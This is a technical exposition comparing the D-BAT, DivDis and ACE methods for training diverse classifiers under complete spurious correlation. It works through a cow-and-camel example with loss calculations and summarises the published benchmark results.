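Under simplifying assumptions, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT does find the second feature. Their Theorem 3.1 has two features, C and S, and a label, Y, each of which is 0 or 1. In the cow example, C is the ground (1 for grass), S is the animal (1 for a cow) and Y is the label (1 for "cow"). The theorem makes three assumptions:

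- In the labelled set, C, S and Y are always equal, and both values are equally common.
- The first classifier uses C and ignores S.
- The unlabelled set is spread evenly over all combinations of C, S and Y that the labelled set lacks.

The conclusion is that the second classifier that minimises the D-BAT objective uses S and ignores C. In symbols, its probability of answering "cow" is P₂(Y = 1 | C = c, S = s) = s. The eight possible combinations have these probabilities:

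| Ground | Animal | Label | Labelled set | Unlabelled set, as the theorem states it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sand | Camel | Camel | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sand | Camel | Cow | 0 | 1/6 |
| Grass | Cow | Cow | 1/2 | 0 |
| Grass | Cow | Camel | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sand | Cow | Cow | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sand | Cow | Camel | 0 | 1/6 |
| Grass | Camel | Cow | 0 | 1/6 |
| Grass | Camel | Camel | 0 | 1/6 |

A classifier receives the ground and the animal but not the label, so the eight rows contain only four different inputs. The labelled set fixes the answers for a camel on sand and a cow on grass. The other two inputs could each be labelled either way, which leaves four candidates: the animal classifier, the ground classifier, a hybrid that outputs "cow" if either feature indicates a cow, and a hybrid that outputs "cow" only if both do. The ground classifier outputs "camel" for a cow on sand and "cow" for a camel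 on grass. The disagreement loss is lowest when the second classifier gives the opposite answer for both inputs with full confidence. Only the animal classifier does this, because each hybrid differs from the ground classifier on just one of the two.

This argument, like the published proof, puts all the weight on the two conflict inputs. The unlabelled set in the theorem's statement also includes the second and fourth rows, which make up a third of it. A camel on sand labelled "cow" never occurs in the labelled set, but without its label it is the same input as any other camel on sand. A second classifier that fits the labels must therefore agree with the first on such an input. If the second classifier must fit the labels exactly, the loss is infinite for all four candidates and can't be used to choose between them. The theorem holds if its last assumption means that no input from the labelled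 set appears in the unlabelled set, so that the mix rate is 100%.

Real data usually violate this assumption, and so does the cow example, with its 80 ordinary photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a looser condition, that the unlabelled set should contain varied enough combinations of the features, but their proof doesn't cover it. Daniels and colleagues prove that D-BAT's disagreement loss is proper only at a mix rate of 100%.

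The theorem also assumes that the classifier receives only two clean values, which matters at least as much. The classifier therefore has no dates or fences to use, and must give every cow on sand the same answer. This alone reduces the possible labellings of 20 conflict cases from about a million to four, before the disagreement loss is applied. With photographs, the network has to extract those two values itself.

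### The task as clustering

If similar photographs must share an answer, it may be simpler to group them first and then label the groups. This makes the task a kind of semi-supervised clustering, which sorts data into groups using partial information about them. In *Semi-supervised Clustering with Example Clusters*, Vens, Verstrynge and Blockeel (2013) studied the closely related problem of clustering a whole dataset consistently with one or more example clusters. They argued that this problem was common but that existing methods handled it badly, and their own method did better than standard ones.

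A simple version for the 100 photographs has three steps:

1. Sort the unlabelled photographs into four clusters. Ideally these are 40 cows on grass, 40 camels on sand, 10 cows on sand and 10 camels on grass.
2. Use the labelled photographs to identify the two clusters that resemble them, and give those clusters the labels "cow" and "camel".
3. Give the two remaining clusters opposite labels, in both possible ways. Labelling the cows on sand "cow" and the camels on grass "camel" produces the animal classifier, and the other way round produces the ground classifier.

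The procedure needs no disagreement loss. It never considers the hybrids, because they would give both remaining clusters the same label.

The procedure's weak point is its first step, since nothing ensures that the four clusters differ by animal and ground. Suppose three numbers describe each photograph: ±3 for the ground and ±1 for the animal, as in the two-weight model, and ±2 for the lighting, with bright and dim photographs equally common among every combination of animal and ground. K-means, a standard clustering method, is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the photographs and the average of their cluster. This total is 400 for clusters based on ground and animal but only 64 for clusters based on ground and lighting, so k-means favours grouping by ground and lighting. Because the labelled photographs also include both bright and dim ones, they then resemble all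 four clusters, which leaves no cluster for the third step. The procedure therefore produces only the ground classifier.

With eight clusters, each combination of ground, animal and lighting would have its own cluster. Four of the clusters would contain no labelled photographs. There would be 16 ways to label those four, and again most would match neither feature.

The simple procedure uses the labelled photographs only after it has formed the clusters. A better algorithm would use them from the start. Some of the labelled photographs of cows on grass are bright and others are dim, which suggests that lighting varies within a cluster and should not be used to split one.

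### A limit on learning from inputs alone

Better clustering algorithms can't remove the need for assumptions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this for the related task of learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled inputs alone. Such a representation describes each input as a list of numbers, with a separate place for each underlying factor, such as the animal or the lighting.

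Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors, z₁ to z_d. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. A simple case has two independent factors that both follow the standard bell curve. Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A world built from z₁ and z₂ can produce exactly the same images, equally often, as a world built from u and v. A method that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes u and v, and it can't determine from the images alone, however many there are, which pair is the real one.

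A similar ambiguity can arise with cows and camels. Suppose the mix rate is 50%, so that animal and ground are independent, and that each value is equally common. A third feature, match, records whether the animal and the ground pair in the usual way. Animal and match are also independent and evenly split, and together they determine the ground. The unlabelled photographs therefore give no reason to describe them by animal and ground rather than by animal and match.

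The labels help here. Every labelled photograph shows a usual match, so the match feature can't explain why some are labelled "cow" and others "camel". Concept extrapolation therefore starts from a better position than unsupervised disentanglement, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the animal, the ground and their hybrids all still fit the labels, and choosing among them takes further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that such assumptions must concern both the model and the data: training has to favour a particular set of solutions, and those solutions have to match how the data arose. In a 2020 follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they stress that real data may have enough structure for this to work.

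Without labels, it can be hard to tell whether a model has separated the underlying factors in its data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation among the models, and the random start and training settings seemed to matter more. Settings that did well on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. Scores that needed no labels were hardly related to how well a model had separated the factors. These figures may not carry over to disagreement methods, but anyone who trains several pairs of classifiers without labelled conflict cases has the same difficulty picking the best pair.

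Benoit and colleagues show how closely the unlabelled data has to suit the model. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five and used group membership as the intended label. The spurious features were two labellings found in earlier research, one that a simple fully connected network (an MLP) learns readily and one that ResNet18, a common image network, learns readily. All three labellings agreed on every picture in the labelled set. The researchers then trained both networks with D-BAT on two different unlabelled sets. In the first, the labelling that the MLP learns readily was wrong on every picture and the other was right on half of them. The MLP reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet18 reached 56.7%. In the second, the two labellings swapped roles, and ResNet18 reached 77.0% and the MLP 55.4%.

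## Making two classifiers independent or opposed

In February 2022, two teams proposed training methods that use the unlabelled set to produce a second classifier. DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), by Lee and colleagues, trains two classifiers whose answers on the unlabelled set are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains the second classifier to give the opposite answer to the first on that set. Zhang and Zhou had used the same basic idea in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity* (2009). They trained classifiers to fit the labels while differing as much as possible on unlabelled data, but then combined them all in a vote instead of picking one.

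### Independent answers: DivDis

DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads. The shared part of the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and each head is a small linear classifier on that list, so a second classifier adds very few weights. Training minimises

label fit + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × label balance,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

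The label fit is each head's ordinary training loss on the labelled photographs. It keeps both heads classifying cows on grass and camels on sand correctly.

The mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's on the unlabelled set:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum runs over the four possible pairs of predictions. The sum is zero when the heads are independent, because p(a, b) then equals p(a) p(b) for every pair. With natural logarithms, its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because each head has two possible outputs.

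A reversed copy of the first head has maximum mutual information with it, just as an exact copy does, because either one fully determines the first head's answer. This is why Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement.

The mutual information term is also zero when one head answers "cow" for every unlabelled photograph, because a constant answer gives no information about the other head. The label balance term penalises this by comparing each head's share of "cow" and "camel" answers, p, with an expected share q, usually taken from the labelled set. The penalty is Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]. If q is half "cow" and half "camel", the penalty is 0 for a head that answers "cow" half the time and 0.69 for one that always does. Lee and colleagues treat this term as optional. Leaving it out lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on their version of Waterbirds but made almost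 no difference on two datasets of faces.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of unlabelled ones, and run both through the network.
2. Compute the label fit of each head on the labelled batch.
3. For each unlabelled photograph, multiply the two heads' probabilities to get a two-by-two table of joint answers. Average these tables over the batch, then compute the mutual information and the label balance from the result.
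4. Change all the weights, in the heads and in the shared part, in the direction that reduces the total loss fastest.

A step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one because the network processes two batches. λ₁ was 10 in most experiments, but up to 1,000 for text.

Lee and colleagues tracked this process on their points in a plane. For about the first 100 steps, the two heads learned almost the same boundary, and the mutual information between them rose. It then fell as the boundaries diverged, until one head used the horizontal position and the other the vertical. In a harder version, they added noise to one coordinate so that the intended boundary no longer fitted every labelled point, but the second head still learned that boundary.

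### Opposite answers: D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues derived D-BAT from a question about the worst case: how wrong could a classifier that fits all the labels be on the unlabelled set? Call the first classifier h₁ and suppose it uses the ground. Its error is the share of unlabelled photographs on which it differs from the intended classifier, which nobody can compute without labels. But the intended classifier also fits the labelled set, so it must be one of the functions that do. Its distance from h₁ therefore can't exceed that of the most distant such function:

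error of h₁ ≤ the largest disagreement between h₁ and any h₂ that fits the labels.

The right-hand side can be computed without new labels. In the 100-photograph example, suppose that every function that fits the labels gives the usual answer on the 80 ordinary photographs. The function most distant from the ground classifier is then the animal classifier, which differs from it on all 20 conflict cases. The bound is therefore 0.2, which is exactly the ground classifier's error. If the network can also change its answers on the ordinary photographs, the bound rises towards 1 and barely limits the error.

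Looking for the largest disagreement also produces a classifier, h₂. The hope is that if the two classifiers are far enough apart, at least one will be close to the correct function, whichever that is. This is not guaranteed. In the counterexample by Benoit and colleagues, many diverse classifiers all do no better than guessing.

The argument adapts discrepancy, an older quantity from the theory of transferring models between datasets. Discrepancy allows any function as the rival, and restricting the rivals to functions that fit the labels gives a tighter bound.

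Two changes turn the bound into a training loss. Pagliardini and colleagues minimise agreement instead of maximising disagreement, and they replace the strict requirement to fit the labels with a weighted sum. The second classifier minimises

label loss + α × average agreement penalty,

and the penalty on one unlabelled photograph is

A = −log [p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance that they would answer differently if each picked an answer at random with those probabilities. When they are confident and opposed, the penalty is close to 0. When they are confident and agree, it has no upper limit. For tasks with more than two labels, D-BAT takes one classifier's top answer as the first class and groups all the others into the second.

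The penalty is an average over single photographs, so a small batch gives a fair estimate of it. Mutual information is harder to estimate from a small batch because it depends on how answers are distributed over the whole set. A batch of ten photographs from the example has about an 11% chance of containing no conflict cases, and in such a batch even the correct pair of classifiers would look completely dependent. Pagliardini and colleagues count being able to use small batches as a practical advantage of their method.

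#### Why D-BAT trains the classifiers in turn

The penalty can be used to train both classifiers at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. On a simple two-dimensional task, it gave two different boundaries, but both were more complicated than those from training the classifiers in turn, and neither was the simplest boundary that fitted the labels. They wanted to keep the simplest one because nobody knows in advance whether it is spurious. D-BAT therefore trains h₁ in the standard way, freezes it, and then trains h₂ as a separate network.

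This order relies on simplicity bias. If standard training leads h₁ to use the ground, h₂ has one definite feature to oppose. Daniels and colleagues note that the method works less well when neither feature is much easier than the other, because the first boundary then tends to cut through the conflict cases. Suppose h₁ outputs "cow" when either the animal or the ground indicates a cow. h₂ would then oppose it on the conflict cases by outputting "cow" only when both do, and training would end with neither classifier using the animal alone.

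#### How strongly to disagree

The weight α matters because the label loss and the penalty pull in opposite directions on ordinary photographs. Suppose the cows on grass in the unlabelled set look just like the labelled ones, and that h₁ is 99% confident that they are cows. The label loss pushes h₂ towards "cow" and the penalty pushes it towards "camel". If p is the probability that h₂ gives to "cow", training minimises

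−log p − 0.8α log (0.99 − 0.98p),

where 0.8 is the share of ordinary photographs in the unlabelled set. With α = 0.01 the best p is still 1. It falls to 0.94 with α = 0.1 and to 0.56 with α = 1, and above about 1.3 the second classifier starts calling cows on grass camels. On a cow on sand, by contrast, no label pulls the other way, so in principle even a tiny α favours the opposite answer.

Pagliardini and colleagues likewise found that smaller weights worked better when the unlabelled set was close to the labelled one. They used a weight of one ten-thousandth for Waterbirds and one millionth for Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node tissue images.

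### Both losses on the 100 photographs

The correct pair is one animal classifier and one ground classifier. On the unlabelled set both answer "cow" for 40 photographs and both answer "camel" for 40. For 10 the animal classifier answers "cow" and the ground classifier "camel", and for the last 10 it is the other way round. Each classifier answers "cow" half the time, so independence would put 25 photographs in each of these four groups. The mutual information is

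0.8 × log(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats,

where DivDis aims for 0. The two classifiers are not independent because the animal and the ground themselves aren't.

Suppose each D-BAT classifier is 99% confident in its answers. On a conflict case, the expression in brackets is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802, which gives a penalty of 0.02. On an ordinary photograph, the expression is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, which gives a penalty of 3.92. The average penalty is 0.8 × 3.92 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 3.14, while D-BAT's target is again 0.

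Comparing the correct pair of classifiers with some wrong pairs shows which pairs each loss favours. Here the mutual information is calculated for fully confident answers, and the D-BAT penalty for answers with 99% confidence.

| First classifier | Second classifier | Disagreements out of 100 | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty | Animals the second gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
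| Ground | Animal | 20 | 0.19 | 3.14 | 100 |
| Ground | Ground | 0 | 0.69 | 3.92 | 80 |
| "Cow" if either feature indicates a cow | "Cow" only if both do | 20 | 0.29 | 3.14 | 90 |
| Ground | Animal, but wrong on 15 cows on grass and 15 camels on sand | 50 | 0 | 1.97 | 70 |
| Ground | Ground, always reversed | 100 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 20 |

The pair in the table that scores best on mutual information includes a second classifier that misidentifies 30 animals, while the pair that scores best on the D-BAT penalty is the ground classifier and its reverse. Both pairs have a higher label loss unless the network can distinguish ordinary unlabelled photographs from labelled ones. How well either method works outside the case it suits best therefore depends on how strongly the labels determine those 80 answers.

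If both classifiers must give the usual answers on all 80 ordinary photographs, mutual information is the more informative of the two losses. No such pair scores below 0.19, and the two hybrids score worse, at 0.29. The D-BAT penalty is 3.14 for the hybrids and the correct pair alike, so D-BAT depends on the first classifier to break the tie.

DivDis assumes that half the unlabelled photographs are conflict cases, while D-BAT assumes that all of them are. Each method's penalty on the correct pair is lowest at that mix rate. With equal numbers of the two kinds of conflict case, the correct pair's mutual information, which DivDis penalises, is log 2 + r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r) at mix rate r. It falls from 0.69 at r = 0 to 0 at r = 50%, then rises to 0.69 again at r = 100%. The D-BAT penalty falls steadily, from 3.92 to 1.97 to 0.02 at the same rates. Daniels and colleagues prove more generally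 that the DivDis loss is proper only when the concepts have no mutual information in the unlabelled set, which typically means a mix rate of 50%.

This probably settles an early dispute about the two methods. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure to use". In the example of points in a plane, they fixed the first classifier as a horizontal line and found that minimising mutual information gave a diagonal line for the second, while maximising disagreement gave the correct vertical one. But they drew their unlabelled points only from the two quarters of the plane where the features conflict. Lee and colleagues had used all four quarters, where the horizontal and vertical classifiers are exactly independent. Benoit and colleagues later proved that, for a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other, the best second classifier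 is the diagonal at a mix rate of 100% and the intended one at 50%.

People usually don't know the mix rate of their unlabelled photographs. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the rate and using the estimate to combine the two losses, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable rate.

### What DivDis achieved

To test DivDis under complete correlation, Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the labelled part of existing datasets. From Waterbirds they dropped 240 of 4,795 pictures, which left every water bird on water and every land bird on land. They made four such datasets from photographs of celebrities, each with a different pair of features. They also used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its spurious feature is the presence of a negation word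 such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. They used the original validation images and sentences, without their labels, as the unlabelled set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The fourth column shows the better result from two reweighting methods, Group DRO and JTT.

| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Standard training | Reweighting | DivDis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
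| Type of bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 49.3 | 73.5 |
| Relation between sentences | Negation word | 22.8 | 40.5 | 71.5 |

DivDis had the best result on five of the six, often by a wide margin. The exception is wavy hair, where even standard training did better, at 71.9%. That score suggests that standard training had already learned much of the intended feature, so a second head had less to add.

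These scores are for the better of two heads, chosen by labelling 16 examples from the unlabelled set. A comparison on the bird pictures shows that these labels can't explain the gain. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way raised worst-group accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.0%. A 2021 method by Damien Teney and colleagues, which trains classifiers to be sensitive to different aspects of the input without using unlabelled data, reached 33.4%. DivDis reached 82.4% because one of its heads had learned to recognise the birds.

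The unlabelled set also suited the method. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, half of each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation images appears on each background. The mix rate is therefore 50%, the rate at which the correct pair has no mutual information, so the 82.4% was measured with DivDis's assumption satisfied.

In MNIST-CIFAR, the pictures with a digit above a car or truck, the digits and vehicles in the unlabelled set were uncorrelated, so the mix rate was again 50%. DivDis reached just over 75% accuracy on the vehicles, while standard training, Group DRO and JTT did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues plot these results against a "mix ratio", which differs from the mix rate because it describes the labelled set. The labelled set's features are completely correlated at a ratio of 0, and its distribution matches that of the unlabelled set at 1. As the ratio rises,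 the labelled set contains more exceptions and standard training catches up with DivDis.

#### More than two features

A harder test had four features. Each picture was a grid of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. All four matched every label. Lee and colleagues took the best head for each feature and compared it with a network trained on data where only that feature predicted the label:

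| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DivDis, two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Trained on that feature | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Two extra heads improved accuracy on the house number and the clothing, but accuracy on the object, the hardest feature, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The method by Teney and colleagues reached 58.4% on the object with 16 separate models.

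#### Data without an engineered correlation

The images in Camelyon17 come from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that contributed no labelled images. Images from different hospitals can differ in many ways, though nobody deliberately added a spurious feature. Using about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

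The results were less impressive on the chest X-rays, where a classifier can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung it treats. Lee and colleagues scored the classifiers by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. DivDis raised the AUC only slightly for patients with no drain, from 0.717 to 0.737, and the AUC for those with one fell from 0.904 to 0.902. The researchers had also selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about the spurious feature in advance, and a hospital may not.

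In the ordinary version of the celebrity faces dataset, the task is to classify hair colour and the labelled set contains exceptions to the correlation. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% on it, whether its settings were tuned on worst-group or average accuracy. JTT reached 81.1% when tuned on worst-group accuracy, but 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy. DivDis was therefore less sensitive to tuning, but far below the best available result. These results are weak evidence about complete correlation, because JTT could learn from the exceptions.

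On ordinary Waterbirds, DivDis reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy and JTT reached 86.7% when both were tuned on that measure. When they were tuned on average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 81.0% for DivDis and 62.5% for JTT. Lee and colleagues also found that settings with high accuracy on held-out labelled pictures tended to have high worst-group accuracy, and concluded that DivDis needs no special labels for tuning. However, the labelled pictures in their datasets included some exceptions to the correlation. When the correlation is complete, a classifier that uses only the background is also perfect on held-out labelled pictures, so the relationship between the two accuracies may well be weaker.

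### What D-BAT achieved

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on six datasets, three of them with complete correlation. In the first of these three, every handwritten digit had its own colour. The second showed digits above clothing, and the third showed digits above vehicles, which is MNIST-CIFAR again. They tried unlabelled sets from the same distribution as the test images and from a different one. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the better of two classifiers.

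| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Digits above clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits above vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds (ordinary version) | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

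The last column has a separate baseline in two rows. For the coloured digits, the researchers trained and tested only on the digits 0 to 4, and used 5 to 9, in random colours, as the unlabelled set. Standard training scored 27.1% on this easier task. For Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, the separate baseline was 51.7%, the same as D-BAT's score.

D-BAT clearly learned a second feature in the completely correlated datasets when the unlabelled images resembled the test images, even though some mix rates were well below the 100% it assumes. With ten colours assigned at random, about 90% of the coloured digits are conflict cases, but placing a random zero or one above a garment or vehicle gives only 50%. D-BAT still scored 94.8% on clothing, presumably because the labels kept the second classifier right on the ordinary pictures. So a loss that isn't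 proper at some mix rate can still produce a good classifier, though not reliably.

The largest drop was on MNIST-CIFAR, from 73.3% to 58.0%. The unlabelled pictures in the second case had zeros and ones above frogs, cats and other things, but no cars or trucks. A frog doesn't indicate either label, so these pictures aren't conflict cases in the usual sense. They can discourage the second classifier from using the digit, but they don't show it any vehicles. The second classifier can also disagree with the first simply by using the digit and reversing its answer whenever the lower half isn't a vehicle. Pagliardini and colleagues emphasise that 58.0% is still above the 50% of standard training, but it is only 8 points better than guessing. Accuracy fell much less with clothing, perhaps because garments are easier to recognise than vehicles in small photographs.

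Results on the natural datasets were mixed. Office-Home hardly changed. Waterbirds gained 2.7 points, but the labelled set in this version has exceptions and the figure is overall accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the 82.4% for DivDis. Camelyon17 gained nearly 13 points, but the best penalty weight there was one millionth, the smallest value tried. At that weight the penalty has almost no influence until the label loss is very small, so something else may have contributed to the gain.

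As with DivDis, the scores hold only if someone can pick the better classifier. Pagliardini and colleagues picked it by its accuracy on validation images. In the three completely correlated datasets, these images paired the features at random, so the selection used labelled conflict cases.

D-BAT has a second use that doesn't require choosing between the classifiers. If two classifiers disagree about an unfamiliar picture, their averaged answer is appropriately uncertain. The researchers trained four classifiers on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures from a different collection. An ordinary ensemble often gave its top answer a probability above 0.9, while the D-BAT ensemble mostly stayed below 0.7. The D-BAT ensemble lost less than one point of accuracy on the familiar classes.

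### Scaling up to ImageNet

The first tests of both methods used fairly small or carefully arranged data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried them on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained five classifiers with each method, using a separate collection, ImageNet-R, as the unlabelled set, and averaged the predictions.

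Neither method helped much. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, an ordinary ensemble scored 39.9%, D-BAT 37.8% and DivDis 36.3%. On heavily corrupted photographs, both methods scored just over 40%, compared with 38.6% for the ordinary ensemble. The five classifiers rarely disagreed. On lightly corrupted photographs, they gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture, out of a possible 5.

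This experiment only partly tested the two methods. Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of a large network and kept the rest fixed, and they trained the D-BAT classifiers all at once, which its inventors advise against. ImageNet also has no known second feature that fits every label, so there may have been little for the methods to find. But the experiment does illustrate that, for a large everyday dataset, it is unclear where to get unlabelled images on which the features predict different labels, or even which features those would be.

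Computation is another obstacle, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of classifiers. Rubinstein and colleagues reduce it by comparing one random pair at each step. They also replace the unlabelled set with labelled examples that are hard for the ensemble, and train the classifiers to disagree on those. With five classifiers, their method raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 43.0%. If the features were completely correlated in the labelled data, however, none of those hard examples would be a conflict case.

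## Disagreeing only where the features conflict

DivDis works best when half the unlabelled photographs are conflict cases, and D-BAT when all of them are, but the people collecting the photographs rarely know the proportion. ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, needs only a lower limit on that proportion. The user sets a minimum mix rate, say 10%, and ACE trains two classifiers to fit the labels and to disagree confidently on that proportion of the unlabelled photographs, without pushing them to disagree on the rest.

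The conflict cases aren't marked, so ACE has to estimate which photographs they are. It selects the photographs on which the two classifiers come closest to disagreeing, trains the classifiers to disagree on those, and then repeats the selection.

### One training step

Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads on a shared network. The heads can disagree about a photograph in two ways. In the pattern cow/camel, head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel". In camel/cow it is the other way round. One step goes as follows:

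1. Run a batch of labelled and a batch of unlabelled photographs through the network, and compute each head's ordinary loss on the labelled ones.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, compute the chance of cow/camel, p₁(cow) × p₂(camel), and the chance of camel/cow, p₁(camel) × p₂(cow).
3. Select the k photographs with the highest chance of cow/camel, and the k with the highest chance of camel/cow.
4. Treat these patterns as labels for the selected photographs, and compute the heads' loss on them.
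5. Change all the weights in the direction that reduces label loss + λ × top-k loss, where the top-k loss is the result of step 4.

The number k is the batch size times the assumed minimum share of that pattern, rounded down. With 64 unlabelled photographs and a minimum of 5% for each pattern, k is 3. The top-k loss is the sum of two averages:

average of −[log p₁(cow) + log p₂(camel)] over the k photographs selected for cow/camel

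\+ average of −[log p₁(camel) + log p₂(cow)] over the k photographs selected for camel/cow.

The update therefore alternates between choosing targets with the weights fixed and changing the weights with the targets fixed. The next step ranks the photographs again, so one that ACE selected by mistake may not be selected again. This is a form of self-training, an older family of methods that use a model's own predictions as labels.

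Ranking the heads' disagreements can find conflict cases even early in training, when both heads rely mostly on the ground. In the two-weight model from earlier, one step of standard training gives an output of 5 for a cow on grass but only −4 for a cow on sand, where the animal's contribution partly cancels the ground's. If the two heads are identical, each pattern of disagreement has probability p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "cow". That is 0.007 for the cow on grass and 0.018 for the cow on sand, so the conflict cases go to the top of both lists.

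Suppose that head 1 relies slightly more on the animal than head 2 does, and that their outputs for a cow on sand are −3.9 and −4.1. The chance of cow/camel is then 0.0195 and the chance of camel/cow is 0.0160. These two chances swap for a camel on grass. The cow/camel list therefore fills with cows on sand and the camel/cow list with camels on grass, and training on these targets pushes head 1 further towards the animal and head 2 further towards the ground.

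This depends on the conflict cases being the photographs for which the network's predictions are least certain. A blurred cow on grass may also get an uncertain prediction and end up near the top of a list. Daniels and colleagues note that training a model on its own predictions can be unstable and reinforce its errors.

### The loss on the 100 photographs

In the correct pair, one head classifies the animal and the other classifies the ground, each with 99% confidence. On a conflict case with the right pattern as its target, the loss is −2 log 0.99, or 0.02. If ACE instead selects an ordinary photograph, one head's target is a label to which it assigns only 1% probability, and the loss is −log 0.99 − log 0.01, or 4.62.

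With an assumed minimum of 10%, ACE selects 5 photographs for each pattern. The unlabelled set has 10 conflict cases of each kind, so all the targets are correct and the total loss is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. With a minimum of 50%, ACE selects 25 for each pattern, and 15 of those are ordinary photographs with wrong targets. The average loss for each pattern is then (10 × 0.02 + 15 × 4.62)/25 = 2.78, and the total is about 5.6.

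| Assumed minimum | Selected per pattern | False targets per pattern | Top-k loss of the correct pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 15 | 5 | 3.10 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 4.64 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 | 5.55 |

The loss stays flat up to the true mix rate of 20% and then jumps. Below that point, the wrong pairs that caused trouble for DivDis and D-BAT no longer score better than the correct pair. The next table gives the top-k loss for an assumed minimum of 20%. Its "pooled" column shows a variant that sets a minimum only for the total number of disagreements, whichever pattern they follow.

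| Head 1 | Head 2 | Separate lists | Pooled | Animals head 2 gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | Animal | 0.04 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Ground | Ground | 9.23 | 4.62 | 80 |
| "Cow" if either feature indicates a cow | "Cow" only if both do | 4.64 | 0.02 | 90 |
| Ground | Animal, but wrong on 15 cows on grass and 15 camels on sand | 0.04 | 0.02 | 70 |
| Ground | Ground, reversed if there is a fence | 0.04 | 0.02 | 68 |
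| Ground | Ground, always reversed | 0.04 | 0.02 | 20 |

D-BAT favoured the reversed ground classifier, and DivDis favoured the pair that misidentifies 30 animals. Both now only tie with the correct pair, because disagreeing more often than the minimum brings no further reward. Training therefore favours the correct pair if the alternatives fit the labels even slightly worse. The separate lists also rule out the two hybrids, which D-BAT could not distinguish from the correct pair. The hybrids always disagree in the same direction, so one of the two lists contains only false targets.

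The fence classifier still ties with the animal classifier, and both fit every label. ACE limits how often the heads disagree but cannot check why they disagree.

Setting the assumed minimum too high brings back the old problem. At 50%, ACE favours the same wrong pair as DivDis, because the pair that misidentifies 30 animals has a loss of 0.04 and the correct pair has a loss of 5.55. Setting it too low is safer but constrains the heads less. At 10%, a second head that copies the ground classifier on half the conflict cases also has a loss of 0.04, and only the network's tendency to treat similar photographs alike would correct those cases. Consistent with this, Daniels and colleagues found that ACE beat the earlier methods when the true rate was at least the assumed minimum and fairly close to it.

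### Separate or pooled minimums

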